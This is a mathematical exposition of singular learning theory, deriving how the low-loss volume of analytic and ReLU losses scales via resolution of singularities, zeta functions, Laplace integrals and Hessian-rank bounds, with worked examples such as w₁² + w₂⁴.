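The law requires conditions on the boundary of W as well as on the loss. Lin requires W to be defined by finitely many analytic inequalities. Even then, the boundary can raise the exponent when the minima lie on it. For example, if W is the part of the plane where both weights are non-negative, cut off at some large value, the loss (w₁ − w₂)² vanishes along a diagonal through W and has exponent ½. The loss (w₁ + w₂)² vanishes only at the corner, and its near-minimal set is a triangle of area ε/2, so its exponent is 1. Without the boundary, its exponent would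 be ½.

Watanabe's statistical theorems require conditions that the volume law does not. One is relatively finite variance, which requires the average squared log-likelihood ratio between the best model and the model at w to be at most a constant times K(w). This always holds when the true distribution is realizable. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

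Derivatives of every order are not enough to replace analyticity. Let K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0. This function is smooth, but all its derivatives at w = 0 are zero, so its Taylor series there is zero everywhere and does not equal the function. The condition K < ε means that 1/w² exceeds log(1/ε), which gives

V(ε) = 2/√(log(1/ε)).

The length is 0.66 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.47 at ε = 10⁻⁸. Squaring ε divides the length by only √2, so V(ε) shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. Both limits for λ are zero, and fitting the general law would require m − 1 = −½. *Meromorphic continuation and non-polar singularities of local zeta functions* (2022) studies other smooth functions for which the standard analysis fails.

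Networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) compute analytic functions of their weights, so for bounded inputs and squared error their excess loss is analytic. ReLU has a corner at zero, and ReLU networks generally fall outside the theorem. Murfet and colleagues give a minimal example with inputs spread uniformly between −N and N, a true function ReLU(x) and a model ReLU(x − b). Up to a constant factor, the excess loss is

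Nb² − ⅔b³ for 0 ≤ b ≤ N, and Nb² − ⅓b³ for −N ≤ b ≤ 0.

The third derivative of K jumps from −2 to −4 at the minimum b = 0, so K is not analytic there. The volume law still holds because K/b² tends to N from both sides, so V(ε) is close to 2√(ε/N) for small ε and λ = ½. Watanabe's theory covers cases like this one, since K may be an analytic function multiplied by a positive factor.

In larger ReLU networks, whether the loss is analytic depends on the parameters. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) considers networks with one input and one hidden layer, fitted to a straight line. The population loss is always analytic in the output weights. It is also analytic in a single neuron's input weight and bias near many parameter values, but the proof does not cover the other values.

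A more general argument uses subanalytic functions instead of analytic ones. These are, roughly, functions assembled from finitely many analytic pieces. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) classifies ReLU and squared error as functions that polynomial equations and inequalities can define, which makes them subanalytic. If only finitely many inputs are possible, as with digital images of a fixed size, the excess loss of a ReLU network under squared error is also subanalytic.

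The volume V(ε) is the integral over W of a function equal to 1 where K(w) < ε and 0 elsewhere. By a theorem of Comte, Lion and Rolin, restated in *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* (2022), such an integral is a sum of products of subanalytic functions of ε and their logarithms. *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions* (2009) proves that integrating such sums gives sums of the same kind. Near zero, a subanalytic function of one variable behaves like a constant times a rational power of that variable. The leading term of V(ε) is therefore Cε^λ times a whole-number power of log(1/ε), as in the analytic case.

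For ReLU networks, though, λ can be zero. The minimum set of a non-constant analytic loss has zero volume, but a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input can give zero excess loss over a region of positive volume. Let the model be ReLU(wx + b) with inputs between 0 and 1, let the true function be zero, and let w and b lie between −1 and 1. The unit outputs zero for every input whenever b ≤ 0 and w + b ≤ 0. These parameters fill an area of 1.5 out of 4, so V(ε) never falls below 1.5 as the tolerance ε shrinks.

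## Why the volume follows a power law: changing coordinates until the loss is a product

The volume law holds for every analytic loss because, near each minimum, a change of coordinates can turn the loss into a product of powers of the new coordinates. The volume is then an elementary integral. The change of coordinates also stretches some parts of parameter space and squeezes others, so the calculation needs one set of exponents for the loss and another for this distortion.

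### One coordinate

Let u run from 0 to 1, and let K = u^(2k) for a positive integer k. The power is even because an excess loss is never negative. Suppose also that volume has density u^h, so that a short interval of length du at u counts as u^h du. The condition K < ε means u < ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating the density up to that point gives

V(ε) = ε^((h+1)/(2k)) / (h + 1).

A larger k makes the loss flatter and lowers the exponent. A larger h leaves less volume near u = 0 and raises it.

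The substitution w = u³, which turned the loss w² into u⁶, shows why the density matters. An interval du corresponds to 3u² du in the old parameter, so h = 2, and the loss u⁶ gives k = 3. The exponent is (2 + 1)/6 = ½, the same as before the substitution. It would drop to 1/6 only if we ignored the density and measured volume evenly in u. The formula also covers priors that vanish at a minimum. The earlier example with Jeffreys' prior has h = 1 and k = 2, which gives ½.

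### Several coordinates: the smallest ratio wins

Now let K = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) on the unit square, with density u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂), and give each coordinate the ratio a_j = (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). For a fixed u₂, the condition K < ε becomes u₁^(2k₁) < ε/u₂^(2k₂). The one-coordinate formula therefore gives the volume in u₁, with this quotient in place of ε as long as it is below 1. If a₁ < a₂, integrating over u₂ gives

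V(ε) = (ε^(a₁)/a₁ − ε^(a₂)/a₂) / (4k₁k₂(a₂ − a₁)).

The term with the smaller ratio, a₁, dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = a₁. For w₁²w₂⁴ with a uniform density, the ratios are ½ and ¼, and the formula gives 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) for each quarter of the square [−1, 1]². The four quarters total 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), which matches the direct calculation.

The reason is geometric, as it was for the two axes of w₁²w₂⁴. The low-loss strips along the edges u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0 have volumes proportional to ε^(a₁) and ε^(a₂), and the first is larger once ε is small enough. The corner affects the leading behaviour only when the ratios a₁ and a₂ are equal, in which case it contributes a logarithmic factor.

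Ganev's *Notes on Flatness and the Real Log Canonical Threshold* gives the formula for any number of coordinates with a uniform density. If the powers n₁, …, n_d in the product are all different, the share of the cube with loss below ε is a sum with one term per coordinate. The i-th term is ε^(1/n_i) times the product of n_i/(n_i − n_j) over the other coordinates j. The highest power gives the smallest exponent, which is λ.

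### Hironaka's theorem supplies the coordinates

Most losses are not products. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ is zero only at the origin, while a product of powers in two coordinates is zero along at least one whole line, so no smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can turn this loss into a product near the origin. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a more general kind of change always works. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, calls this theorem the foundation of singular learning theory.

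The theorem provides a d-dimensional space M and an analytic map g from M to the parameter space. M may be curved, so it generally needs several overlapping coordinate systems, which mathematicians call charts. Around every point of M that g sends to a minimum, there is a chart with coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which

K(g(u)) = a(u) u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

|det Dg(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

The functions a and b are positive, and the exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers. The determinant is the factor by which g stretches volume, so it supplies the density in the one-coordinate calculation.

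Two further properties of the map g let us compute V(ε) on M instead of on W. The map is one-to-one outside the minimum set W₀, which has zero volume, so no region counts twice. It is also proper, meaning that the points of M that g sends into a closed bounded set also form a closed bounded set. Finitely many charts therefore cover everything that g sends to W₀.

As with the balls in the argument for the global coefficient, V(ε) for small ε lies between the volume from any one chart and the sum over all of them. If the charts are small enough, a(u) and b(u) stay between positive constants and cannot affect the exponent. Each chart contributes its smallest ratio, and the chart with the smallest of these dominates:

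λ = min over charts, min over j, of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

The minimum excludes coordinates with k_j = 0. The coefficient is rational because every h_j and k_j is an integer. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain the minimum, so it lies between 1 and d.

These bounds determine the exponent but don't show that a single constant C exists. To show this, Lin (2010) divides the integral among the charts with smooth weights that add up to one, then expands the remaining smooth factors in each chart as Taylor polynomials (*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*). Their constant terms give the leading behaviour. The higher terms contain extra powers of the u_j, which act like a larger h_j and so cannot produce a smaller exponent.

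### Two blow-ups for w₁² + w₂⁴

Watanabe notes that a finite sequence of blow-ups is enough to construct g. Blowing up the origin of the plane replaces that point with the set of all lines through it. Paths that reach the origin along different lines then end at different points. Two charts cover the new space. One uses w₁ and the slope w₂/w₁ as coordinates, and the other, needed for the vertical line, uses w₂ and the inverse slope w₁/w₂.

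For K = w₁² + w₂⁴, the first chart sets w₁ = x and w₂ = xy. The loss becomes

K = x² + x⁴y⁴ = x²(1 + x²y⁴),

and the stretching factor is |x|. The bracket is never zero, so this is already a product of the required form, with k = 1 and h = 1 for x. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The second chart sets w₁ = xy and w₂ = y. The loss becomes

K = x²y² + y⁴ = y²(x² + y²),

with stretching factor |y|. The factor x² + y² is zero at the origin of this chart, so we need a second blow-up there. It again gives two charts.

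In one of them, x = s and y = st. The loss becomes s²t²(s² + s²t²) = s⁴t²(1 + t²). The new substitution stretches area by |s|, which multiplies the earlier factor |y| = |st| to give s²|t|. The coordinate s therefore has ratio (2 + 1)/4 = ¾, and t has ratio (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

In the other, x = st and y = t. The loss is t²(s²t² + t²) = t⁴(1 + s²) and the stretching factor is t², so the ratio is again ¾. All the charts now have the required form:

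| Original parameters | Loss | Stretching factor | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = x, w₂ = xy | x²(1 + x²y⁴) | \|x\| | 1 |
| w₁ = s²t, w₂ = st | s⁴t²(1 + t²) | s²\|t\| | ¾ and 1 |
| w₁ = st², w₂ = t | t⁴(1 + s²) | t² | ¾ |

The smallest ratio is ¾, and no chart contains it twice, so λ = ¾ and m = 1.

We can confirm this without blow-ups. Set w₁ = ε^(1/2)s and w₂ = ε^(1/4)t. The condition K < ε becomes s² + t⁴ < 1, which no longer involves ε, and areas scale by ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4). Hence

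V(ε) = ε^(3/4) × (area of the region s² + t⁴ < 1) ≈ 3.496 ε^(3/4).

The last chart in the table gives the same constant. It covers the whole plane except the line w₂ = 0, which has zero area. For fixed s, integrating t² over t⁴ < ε/(1 + s²) gives ⅔ε^(3/4)(1 + s²)^(−3/4), and integrating this over all s gives 3.496 ε^(3/4).

Rescaling is quicker here, but it depends on the special form of the loss, while blow-ups work for every analytic loss. For w₁²w₂⁴, many rescalings remove ε from the condition, but each leaves a region of infinite area, so rescaling does not determine the exponent.

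We can check this on the bowl w₁² + w₂². The first chart gives x²(1 + y²) with stretching factor |x|, and the other chart is the same with the coordinates exchanged. The only ratio is 1, which equals d/2 for d = 2. Ganev shows that blowing up the origin with d parameters gives the stretching factor |x|^(d−1), so the ratio is d/2. Polar coordinates give the same answer, since the loss is r² and the density is proportional to r^(d−1).

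A resolution is not unique, and unnecessary blow-ups add ratios. Blowing up the bowl again, at the origin of its first chart, adds the ratio 3/2 but leaves the minimum at 1. The minimum is the same for every choice of g, because V(ε) is defined using only the original loss and parameters.

A ratio that does not affect λ in one region may determine it in another. Lin illustrates this with a function whose square is w₁²w₂⁴. Blowing up the origin for this loss gives a ratio of (1 + 1)/6 = ⅓, but the minimum in the full square is ¼, so λ = ¼ there. The triangle 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 1 touches the flat axis w₂ = 0 only at its corner, and a direct calculation gives V(ε) = (3/2)ε^(1/3) − ε^(1/2), so λ = ⅓. The triangle on the other side of the diagonal contains part of the flat axis and still has λ = ¼. Lin handles such regions in general by resolving the functions that define the boundary together with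 the loss.

### The same exponent in two other integrals

The exponent also appears in the zeta function of the loss,

ζ(z) = ∫_W K(w)^z dw = ∫ t^z dV(t).

The second integral groups parameters by their loss t, with dV(t) standing for the volume of those with loss between t and t + dt. If V(t) = Ct^λ for t between 0 and 1, this part of the integral is

∫₀¹ t^z Cλt^(λ−1) dt = Cλ/(z + λ).

The integral converges only when the real part of z exceeds −λ, but the expression on the right is defined for every z except −λ, where it has a pole. Parameters with loss above any fixed positive level contribute no poles. Terms of V(t) with larger exponents give poles further to the left, and a power of log(1/t) raises the order of the pole. The largest pole of ζ is therefore −λ, and its order is m.

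For a product of powers on the unit cube, the zeta function is itself a product,

ζ(z) = 1/(2k₁z + h₁ + 1) × ⋯ × 1/(2k_d z + h_d + 1).

Each factor has its pole at the negative of its coordinate's ratio, so the smallest ratio gives the largest pole. This proves the rule for any number of coordinates. *Poles of Archimedean zeta functions for analytic mappings* (2010) uses the zeta function to show that the minimum is the same for every resolution.

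For the example w₁²w₂⁴, the zeta function on the square is 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), with poles at −½ and −¼. Substituting V(t) = 8t^(1/4) − 4t^(1/2) into ∫t^z dV(t) gives the same function. Lin integrates K^(−z) instead, which makes the poles positive and λ the smallest of them.

The other integral is the total Bayesian weight after n observations under a uniform prior, up to a constant factor. Grouping parameters by their loss, as for the quadratic minimum, turns it into

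∫_W e^(−nK(w)) dw = n∫e^(−nt)V(t) dt.

Insert V(t) ≈ Ct^λ(log 1/t)^(m−1) and set t = s/n. The logarithm becomes log n − log s, and log n dominates because only moderate values of s matter. The result is

∫_W e^(−nK(w)) dw ≈ CΓ(λ + 1) n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1).

Parameters with loss above a fixed level δ add at most e^(−nδ) times the volume of W, which is negligible for large n. The constant differs from the one in V(1/n) only by a gamma function factor.

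For w₁² + w₂⁴ over the whole plane, the integral is the product of an integral over w₁, equal to √(π/n), and an integral over w₂, equal to about 1.813 n^(−1/4). The product is about 3.213 n^(−3/4). The general formula gives the same coefficient, 3.496 × Γ(7/4) ≈ 3.213.

Lin lists the volume, the zeta function and the Laplace integral as equivalent definitions of the threshold. The volume is the easiest to picture, but the other two simplify some proofs. For example, if a loss is a sum K₁ + K₂ whose terms share no parameters, its Laplace integral is the product of the integrals for K₁ and K₂, so the exponents add. The exponent for w₁² + w₂⁴ is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾.

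The rule also shortens a calculation that Ganev adapts from Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. The loss is

K(a, b, c) = (ab + c)² + 3a²b⁴,

and its minimum set consists of the a-axis and the b-axis. Ganev resolves it with a series of blow-ups and finds a local coefficient of ¾ everywhere on the a-axis, including the origin, and 1 on the rest of the b-axis. Replacing c by c′ = ab + c preserves volume and separates the loss into c′² and 3a²b⁴. The first part contributes ½ at every minimum. The second contributes ¼ on the a-axis and ½ on the rest of the b-axis, which gives Ganev's totals.

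If nK(w) in the Laplace integral is replaced by nL_n(w), where L_n is the training loss, the integral becomes the evidence. Watanabe's free-energy formula gives the negative log evidence as nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a random term that stays bounded in probability, where w₀ is a best parameter. The formula requires Watanabe's statistical conditions as well as the volume law. At a single non-degenerate minimum, the λ log n term is the (d/2) log n of the Bayesian information criterion.

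### From a question about integrals to a theory of learning

The mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Saito (2007), in *On Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, credits Bernstein and Gel'fand (1969) and Atiyah (1970) with extending integrals of this kind to all complex z by resolving singularities. For functions that meet a non-degeneracy condition, Varchenko's 1976 paper on the asymptotics of integrals showed how to read the exponent from the Newton polygon, a diagram of the powers that occur in the function.

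Bernstein's name is also attached to a method that needs no resolution. For the bowl K = w₁² + … + w_d², adding up the second derivatives of K^(z+1) in each parameter gives

4(z + 1)(z + d/2) K^z.

Integration by parts therefore lets us write ζ(z) as an integral containing K^(z+1), divided by 4(z + 1)(z + d/2). That integral converges further to the left, so repeating the step extends ζ to all z. The polynomial (z + 1)(z + d/2) is the Bernstein–Sato polynomial of the bowl. Saito proves that −λ is always a root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, and for the bowl that root is −d/2.

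Watanabe brought these results into statistics in the 2001 paper that introduced the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues cite Theorem 7.1 of the 2009 book for the rigorous link between volume scaling and free energy. Classical formulas for the Laplace integral did not allow for a boundary, and Lin extended them to parameter regions with analytic boundaries.

### Real and complex thresholds

Algebraic geometers usually work with complex numbers, and the complex threshold of a loss can differ from λ, the real threshold. Saito's paper answers questions from Watanabe on this point. Both thresholds are minima of the same kind of ratio, and a single resolution can supply both. The complex threshold is the minimum over every surface on which the resolved function vanishes. The real threshold is the minimum over only those surfaces that have real points, so it is at least as large as the complex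 one.

Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, works through the bowl x² + y² + z². Blowing up the origin gives u²(1 + v² + w²) with stretching factor u², so u has ratio 3/2. The bracket is never zero for real v and w, so the real threshold λ is 3/2. Over the complex numbers, the bracket vanishes on a surface with ratio 1, so the complex threshold is 1. The largest root of the bowl's Bernstein–Sato polynomial is −1, which is minus the complex threshold, and the other root is −3/2, which is −λ.

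λ and the complex threshold can differ even when both are below 1. Saito adds a suitable polynomial of degree six to (x² + y² + z²)². Near the origin, the sum behaves like the fourth power of the distance, so its low-loss volume shrinks as ε^(3/4) and λ = ¾, but its complex threshold is ⅔. Using a complex threshold in place of λ can therefore make a model look simpler than it is.

The conventions also differ by a factor of two. For a complex function f, the threshold is the value of s at which the integral of |f|^(−2s) near the point first becomes infinite as s increases, and the volume of the set |f| < ε shrinks as ε to the power of twice the threshold. Lin attributes the 2 to the fact that d complex parameters are 2d real ones. For f(z) = z, the set |z| < ε is a disc of area πε², and the threshold is 1. In the real case, |x| < ε is an interval of length 2ε, and the threshold is also 1.

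Using |f|^(−s) instead of |f|^(−2s) would double the complex threshold, not halve it as Grulha remarks, since |z|^(−s) has a finite integral near zero for every s below 2. Squaring a real function f to get the loss does halve the threshold, because f² < ε means |f| < √ε.

### Recovering the later exponents

The volume has further terms after the leading one, and Grulha shows how to recover them from V(ε) in the complex setting. The leading exponent is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε, and half of it is the threshold. Dividing V(ε) by the leading power of ε and a power of the logarithm gives a finite non-zero limit for only one power of the logarithm, and that limit is the coefficient. Subtracting this leading term and repeating the procedure on the remainder gives the next exponent, and so on. The proof assumes the classical expansion of V(ε) into such terms.

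The procedure recovers only the actual poles of the zeta function. A particular resolution can also produce ratios that never appear in the volume, either because they come from unnecessary blow-ups or because contributions from different charts cancel.

For f = x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, Grulha finds

V(ε) = c₁ε^(5/6) + c₂ε^(6/7) + smaller terms,

which corresponds to thresholds of 5/12 and 3/7. The resolution also suggests 4/7, but Grulha leaves open whether its contributions cancel. Even the first two exponents would be hard to separate numerically, because they differ by only 1/42. To halve the second term relative to the first, ε has to shrink by a factor of 2⁴², or about 4 trillion.

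## Flat directions: what the Hessian's rank does and does not determine

Blow-ups give the exponent for every analytic loss, but they take several steps even with two parameters. The Hessian's rank r, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is easier to compute but does not determine the exponent at a degenerate minimum. Replacing d with r in the quadratic law gives λ = r/2, which is correct for the two-weight valley, where r = 1 and λ = ½, but wrong for w₁² + w₂⁴, where r is also 1 but λ = ¾.

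### When counting eigenvalues works

Suppose the minimum set W₀ is a smooth surface of codimension q. The gradient of K is zero everywhere on W₀, so K has zero curvature in the d − q directions tangent to the surface, and the Hessian's rank is at most q. Suppose also that the rank equals q at every point of W₀. Then K curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the surface.

We can then cut the near-minimal set into thin slices perpendicular to W₀. Within each slice the loss is a bowl with q positive curvatures, so the ellipsoid formula gives the slice's volume, with q in place of d. Adding up the slices gives

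V(ε) ≈ [(2πε)^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)] × ∫ dS / √det′H, taken over W₀,

where dS is a small piece of the surface and the reduced determinant det′H is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. If the boundary of the region W cuts across W₀, the slices there are incomplete, but their share of the total goes to zero with ε. Hence λ = q/2 and m = 1. The curvatures again affect only the constant.

For the valley ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the non-zero eigenvalue at (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a², and a short piece of the curve has length √(1 + 1/a⁴) da. Dividing this length by the square root of the eigenvalue gives da/a. In the square where both weights lie between −2 and 2, a runs from ½ to 2 on one branch, so the integral is log 4, and the other branch contributes the same amount. Multiplying the sum of the two by the prefactor 2√(2ε) gives 4√2 log 4 · √ε, or about 7.84√ε, as found earlier.

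Mathematicians call this combination of a smooth minimum set and full curvature across it the Morse–Bott property. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that for twice continuously differentiable functions it is equivalent, near a minimum, to quadratic growth, which means that

K(w) ≥ (μ/2) dist(w, W₀)²

for some μ > 0, where dist is the distance to the nearest point of W₀. Quadratic growth alone therefore forces the minimum set to be smooth, and a loss whose valleys cross cannot have it at the crossing.

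Rebjock and Boumal also give a condition for regression models that fit their data exactly. If the matrix of first derivatives of the predictions has the same rank at all parameters near W₀, the squared error has the Morse–Bott property. In the two-weight model, the derivatives of w₁w₂ are w₂ and w₁, which are never both zero on the hyperbola, so the condition holds there. If the true slope is 0, both derivatives are zero where the axes cross, and the condition fails at that point. The property can also fail in larger matrix factorizations when the true matrix has a lower rank than the factors allow, meaning that the network has more hidden units than it needs.

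Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that λ is ½(N − N_free) if N_free of the N parameters can vary without affecting the loss and all the others contribute quadratic terms. They warn that λ can differ from half the Hessian's rank when the loss is quartic in some direction or the set of minima crosses itself.

### Squares plus a remainder

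We can say exactly what the rank leaves out. The splitting lemma, due to René Thom, states that near any minimum with Hessian rank r there are coordinates in which

K = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v),

where v stands for the other d − r coordinates and g has no constant, linear or quadratic part. Muta and Imaizumi prove it in three steps.

First, rotate the axes so that the u directions carry the positive eigenvalues and the v directions the zero ones. Second, hold v fixed and minimize K over u. Because K curves upwards in every u direction, the minimizing value σ(v) is unique near the minimum and depends smoothly on v. Third, measure u from σ(v) instead of from zero. For each v, the loss is now its lowest value, K(σ(v), v), plus a bowl in u. The curvatures of this bowl may vary from point to point, but rescaling u by a smoothly varying matrix turns it into a plain sum of squares. The remainder is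 therefore

g(v) = K(σ(v), v),

the lowest loss attainable for a given v.

When K is analytic, the new coordinates and g can be analytic too. *Grauert's Approximation Theorem in any Characteristic and Applications* (2025) proves the lemma for convergent power series, with a remainder that is unique up to a change of coordinates. An earlier proof for convergent series assumed an isolated singularity, which excludes minima that lie in a continuous family.

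The minimization in the second step matters. Consider

K = (w₁ − w₂²)² + w₂⁸.

The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, with the zero in the w₂ direction. For a given w₂, the loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂², where it equals w₂⁸. The near-minimal set bends along this parabola, so the remainder is g(w₂) = w₂⁸. The loss along the w₂ axis is w₂⁴ + w₂⁸, and reading the remainder from its leading term would wrongly give a quartic.

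### Adding the exponents

As the Laplace integral showed, exponents add when a loss is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v) of two terms in separate parameters. Working with the volumes gives the constant as well. If V₁ = C₁ε^a and V₂ = C₂ε^b, integrating over the possible values of K₁ gives

V(ε) = C₁C₂ [Γ(a + 1)Γ(b + 1)/Γ(a + b + 1)] ε^(a+b).

For w₁² + w₂⁴ this gives the coefficient 3.496 again.

Amir and Ghosh (2026), in *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics*, state the rule for the exponent of any sum of even powers c_j u_j^(2k_j) with volume density proportional to the product of the |u_j|^(h_j). The exponent is the sum of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), whereas for a product of powers it is the smallest of these ratios.

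Complex thresholds follow a different rule. *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) gives the threshold of a sum of two functions in separate variables as the smaller of 1 and the sum of their thresholds. Each square contributes ½, so two squares bring the threshold to 1, and adding squares of further parameters leaves it there.

Applied to the splitting lemma, additivity gives

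λ = r/2 + λ(g).

The Hessian determines the first term but contains no information about the second. For an analytic loss, λ(g) is zero only if g is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum. In that case, called the Morse–Bott case, K is a sum of r squares and W₀ is a smooth surface of codimension r. Counting eigenvalues therefore gives the right exponent only in the Morse–Bott case.

The Hessian can have a zero eigenvalue even at an isolated minimum. Amir and Ghosh give the example of a model with one parameter t that predicts the mean t³ with Gaussian noise of variance one. Different values of t give different predictions, so when the true value is t = 0, no other value minimizes the loss. The excess loss is then t⁶/2, so the Hessian at t = 0 has rank 0, the remainder is the whole loss, and λ = 1/6.

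### Bounds from the rank and the codimension

Although the Hessian does not determine λ(g), it does limit it. Near its minimum, g is non-negative and has no quadratic part. It cannot start with a cubic term either, because reversing the sign of v would make that term negative. So g starts at order four or higher, and close to the minimum it is at most A|v|⁴ for some constant A. The set where g < ε then contains a ball of radius (ε/A)^(1/4) in d − r dimensions, whose volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). Hence λ(g) is at most (d − r)/4, and

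r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound in the form r ≤ 2λ. The upper bound, which the loss |u|² + |v|⁴ attains, implies that a single zero eigenvalue lowers the exponent by at least ¼ from its non-degenerate value d/2. But when most eigenvalues are zero, the bounds are far apart. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, they only place λ between 500 and 250,250.

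The dimension of W₀ gives another upper bound. Near a smooth piece of W₀ with codimension q, K is at most a constant times the squared distance to W₀. The near-minimal set therefore contains a tube around that piece with radius proportional to √ε, and the tube's volume is proportional to ε^(q/2). So

λ ≤ q/2.

If several pieces of W₀ meet at the minimum, the one with the largest dimension gives the best bound.

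This second bound requires only some knowledge of the model's symmetries. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in a transformer's attention head, two of the weight matrices, W_O and W_V, affect the output only through their product. Replacing W_O by W_O J⁻¹ and W_V by J W_V leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix J. If the inner dimension is 64 and both matrices have rank 64, varying J changes the weights along 64² = 4,096 dimensions without changing the output, which lowers the upper bound on λ by half that number, 2,048, for each such head.

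The table applies the bounds to six losses with a minimum at the origin. The upper limit is the smaller of q/2 and (d + r)/4.

| Excess loss K | Rank r | Codimension q | Bounds on λ | λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 2 | ½ to ¾ | ¾ | 1 |
| (w₁ − w₂²)² + w₂⁸ | 1 | 2 | ½ to ¾ | ⅝ | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 2 | 0 to ½ | ½ | 1 |
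| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1 | 0 to ½ | ¼ | 1 |

The second, third and fourth losses have the same Hessian, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but three different exponents. The last two losses both have a zero Hessian. Rank and codimension together don't determine the exponent either, since the second and third losses have the same r and q. A lower rank also doesn't guarantee a lower exponent. The Hessian of w₁² has rank 1 and that of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has rank 0 at the origin, but both losses have λ = ½.

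### Three minima of one small network

Muta and Imaizumi work out a case in which the rank and the exponent order the minima of a network differently. Their network has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, and it predicts UVx, where V is a 2×3 matrix and U is a 10×2 matrix. The true matrix has rank one, so one hidden unit is enough and the other is spare. The three minima in the table compute the same function and differ only in the spare unit's weights.

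| Spare unit's incoming weights | Spare unit's outgoing weights | Rank r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | not all zero | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| not all zero | zero | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| zero | zero | 12 | 6 | 7 |

Near the third minimum, a change of coordinates turns the loss, up to constant factors, into a sum of twelve squares plus |a|²|b|², where a is a vector of nine coordinates from the outgoing side and b is a vector of two from the incoming side. If a is not zero, the last term acts like two more squares, which gives the rank of 14 at the first minimum. If b is not zero, it acts like nine more, which gives the rank of 21 at the second.

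When a and b are both zero, the term has order four and does not appear in the Hessian. In polar coordinates the term is |a|²|b|², with density |a|⁸|b|. The ratios are 9/2 and 1, and the remainder's exponent is the smaller one, so λ = 6 + 1 = 7. Half the codimension gives an upper bound of 7 as well, because the larger piece of W₀ through this minimum, where b = 0, has codimension 14.

Low-loss volume shrinks at the same rate around the third minimum as around the first, even though the third looks simpler by Hessian rank. Both exponents are well below d/2, which is 13 for this network's 26 weights.

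### What the rank measures

The Hessian's rank is the number of independent directions in which a model's predictions change to first order. For squared error at a perfect fit, Bushnaq and colleagues write the Hessian as an average of products of the outputs' first derivatives. Each output on each example contributes a matrix of rank at most one, so with 1,000 examples and ten outputs each, the rank cannot exceed 10,000, however many parameters the network has.

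Muta and Imaizumi use this first-order property to bound how many different models lie near a minimum. For log-likelihood losses with a realizable truth, moving along a direction of zero curvature has no first-order effect on the loss of any example. In a ball of small radius ρ around the minimum, such moves change these losses by at most Cρ² for some constant C. To approximate every model in the ball to within τ, for any τ above Cρ², it is therefore enough to cover an r-dimensional ball, which takes at most

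(1 + 2L/(τ − Cρ²))^r

models, where L is another constant. Muta and Imaizumi then replace r by 2λ, which can only increase the bound, and derive a bound on the gap between training loss and population loss. Minima with smaller λ get a smaller bound. But the version with r is at least as tight, so the argument does not show that λ predicts generalization better than the rank does.

The rank may also be hard to count in practice. Muta and Imaizumi computed Hessian eigenvalues for small GELU networks whose weights they chose to make the output always zero. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, with no clear gap between the positive ones and zero. Estimates of 2λ were roughly above the number of large eigenvalues, and they suggest using 2λ to decide how many eigenvalues to keep. This is weak support for the theorem because it concerns all positive eigenvalues, including the tiny ones. The results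 for ReLU networks, whose losses need not be analytic, did not clearly fit the pattern.

### Growth along a path is not volume

Another way to describe a flat minimum is by how slowly the loss rises as we move away from it. For analytic losses, the Łojasiewicz inequality states that near a minimum

K(w) ≥ c · dist(w, W₀)^α

for some positive constants c and α. The smallest α that works, a Łojasiewicz exponent, measures the slowest growth away from the minimum set. Quadratic growth is the case α = 2.

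This exponent matters for training because gradient descent usually converges slowly when the loss grows slowly away from its minimum. Rebjock and Boumal note that gradient descent converges only sublinearly on the loss x⁴, so the error eventually stops falling by a fixed factor per step.

But α does not determine the volume. The losses w₁² + w₂⁴, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁⁴, all in two parameters, have α = 4, but their values of λ are ¾, ½ and ¼. The slowest growth away from W₀ is quartic in each case, but the volume also depends on how the loss behaves in the other direction. α does give a lower bound on λ. The near-minimal set lies within a distance (ε/c)^(1/α) of W₀, so its volume is at most proportional to ε^(q/α), and therefore λ ≥ q/α.

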